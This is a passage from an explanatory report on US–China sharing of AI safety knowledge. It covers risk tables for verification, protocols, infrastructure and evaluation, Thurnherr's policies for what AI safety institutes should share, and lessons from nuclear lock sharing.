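- advance the most capable AI systems in general;
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead;
- expose other secrets that matter to national security;
- give a rival an opportunity to cause harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

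| Area | Effect on AI capabilities | Secrets at risk | Opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI systems | Usually small, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security | A rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols: written standards and best practices | Small, because they record what both sides already know | Few, if the protocols avoid sensitive topics | States could steer standards to suit themselves |
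| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Tools for safety research can also speed up other research | Each side might have to describe its existing systems | A rival could misuse or sabotage shared computers |
| Evaluation: ways to test models | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities can also improve it | Tests of cyberattack abilities may draw on secrets | Joint tests could give a rival access to models |

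Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation. They do not rank the areas further or advise against cooperation on the harder two.

One of their examples shows how sharing a testing method can reveal ways to improve a model. Testers who want to know the most a model can do may tell it to "think step by step", which greatly improves its results on many tasks. Developers have since built this instruction into some of their models. A government that shared a similar technique before it was widely known would help its rival build a better model.

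The risk also depends on how much the receiver can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors of AI data centres could likewise check how much computing power a country had used without seeing what it had built.

The ranking rests on the researchers' judgement, and they did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area. Sharing can be safe because the information shared has little value. For example, protocols that record what both sides already know have a low *k* but also a low *b*. They may still help if they get both sides to follow the same precautions, which is the kind of cooperation the second claim predicts.

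American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China became the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. The two governments have cooperated much less. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but nothing suggests that years of joint papers led to this agreement.

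### What government institutes should share, and when

The UK and US governments each have an institute that tests advanced AI models, and both have belonged to an international network of similar institutes. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes three policies for sharing information with the other members. Which policy applies depends on whether the information includes a company's trade secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

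| Policy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results for released models |
| Withhold by default | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, trade secrets |

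Whether to share test results can depend on timing. Thurnherr would withhold the results of tests on an unreleased model but consider sharing them after the release. Sharing them earlier could show competitors what is coming. After the release, the results have less commercial value, but a partner receives them too late to prepare for the model or ask for changes.

The institutes also depend on companies that may be free to refuse access to their models. If an institute passes a company's secrets to a partner, the company may not tell the institute about its next model. Sharing between governments can therefore reduce sharing by companies. An institute that shares nothing avoids this risk, but its partners may duplicate its work or adopt conflicting standards.

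Thurnherr expects sharing to build trust that could support closer cooperation later. This is a version of the second claim, and Thurnherr offers no evidence for it. Thurnherr also raises an objection to sharing even harmless methods. If every institute adopts the same tests, they may all miss the same danger.

### Locks for an enemy's nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States had permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without authorisation from setting off a nuclear weapon. If the Soviet Union installed such locks, a rogue officer would be less likely to start a war, but Soviet leaders could still use their weapons against the United States.

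The United States shared the basic designs. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it did so because both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. In the first section's terms, *h* was large and *k* was small, so the United States could gain even if it got nothing back. This is a rare case of a state acting on the first claim alone, and it happened during one of the most dangerous periods of the Cold War.

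Safety technology is harder to share when it is more complex. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied cases in which the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia or China, and cases in which such cooperation failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), he found that sharing complex safety technologies requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

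Suppose a lock is built deep into a weapon's electronics. A general description will not be enough, so engineers from the two countries have to discuss how the lock fits the weapon. The giver may reveal how to get around its own locks, and the receiver may reveal how its weapons work. The receiver also has to trust that the giver has not hidden a way to disable the weapon. Greater complexity therefore raises *k* for the giver and makes sharing riskier for the receiver, even though both want to prevent an accident.

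AI safety methods also vary in how much developers must share to pass them on. One developer can describe to another, in a single sentence, the idea of using a second model to screen questions about chemical weapons, but helping the other developer build a reliable screening model might mean sharing training data and working inside each other's systems.

Much AI safety research would be harder to share than the comparison with nuclear locks suggests, because a safety method can also make an AI model more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on people's ratings of its answers can improve both its safety and its performance. A state that shared such a method would strengthen its rival as well as protect itself.

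Secrecy may also protect less than governments hope. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the American atomic bomb project despite its tight security. If a rival will soon learn something anyway, a state loses less by sharing it.

The nuclear record is less encouraging about trading knowledge for restraint. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one analysis that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to lock in American dominance. Stafford and Trager modelled a deal in which a leader shares older discoveries with a laggard that stops racing. That deal would also keep the leader ahead, so a laggard that cared about its standing might refuse it even if the technology was worth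 more to it than the race.
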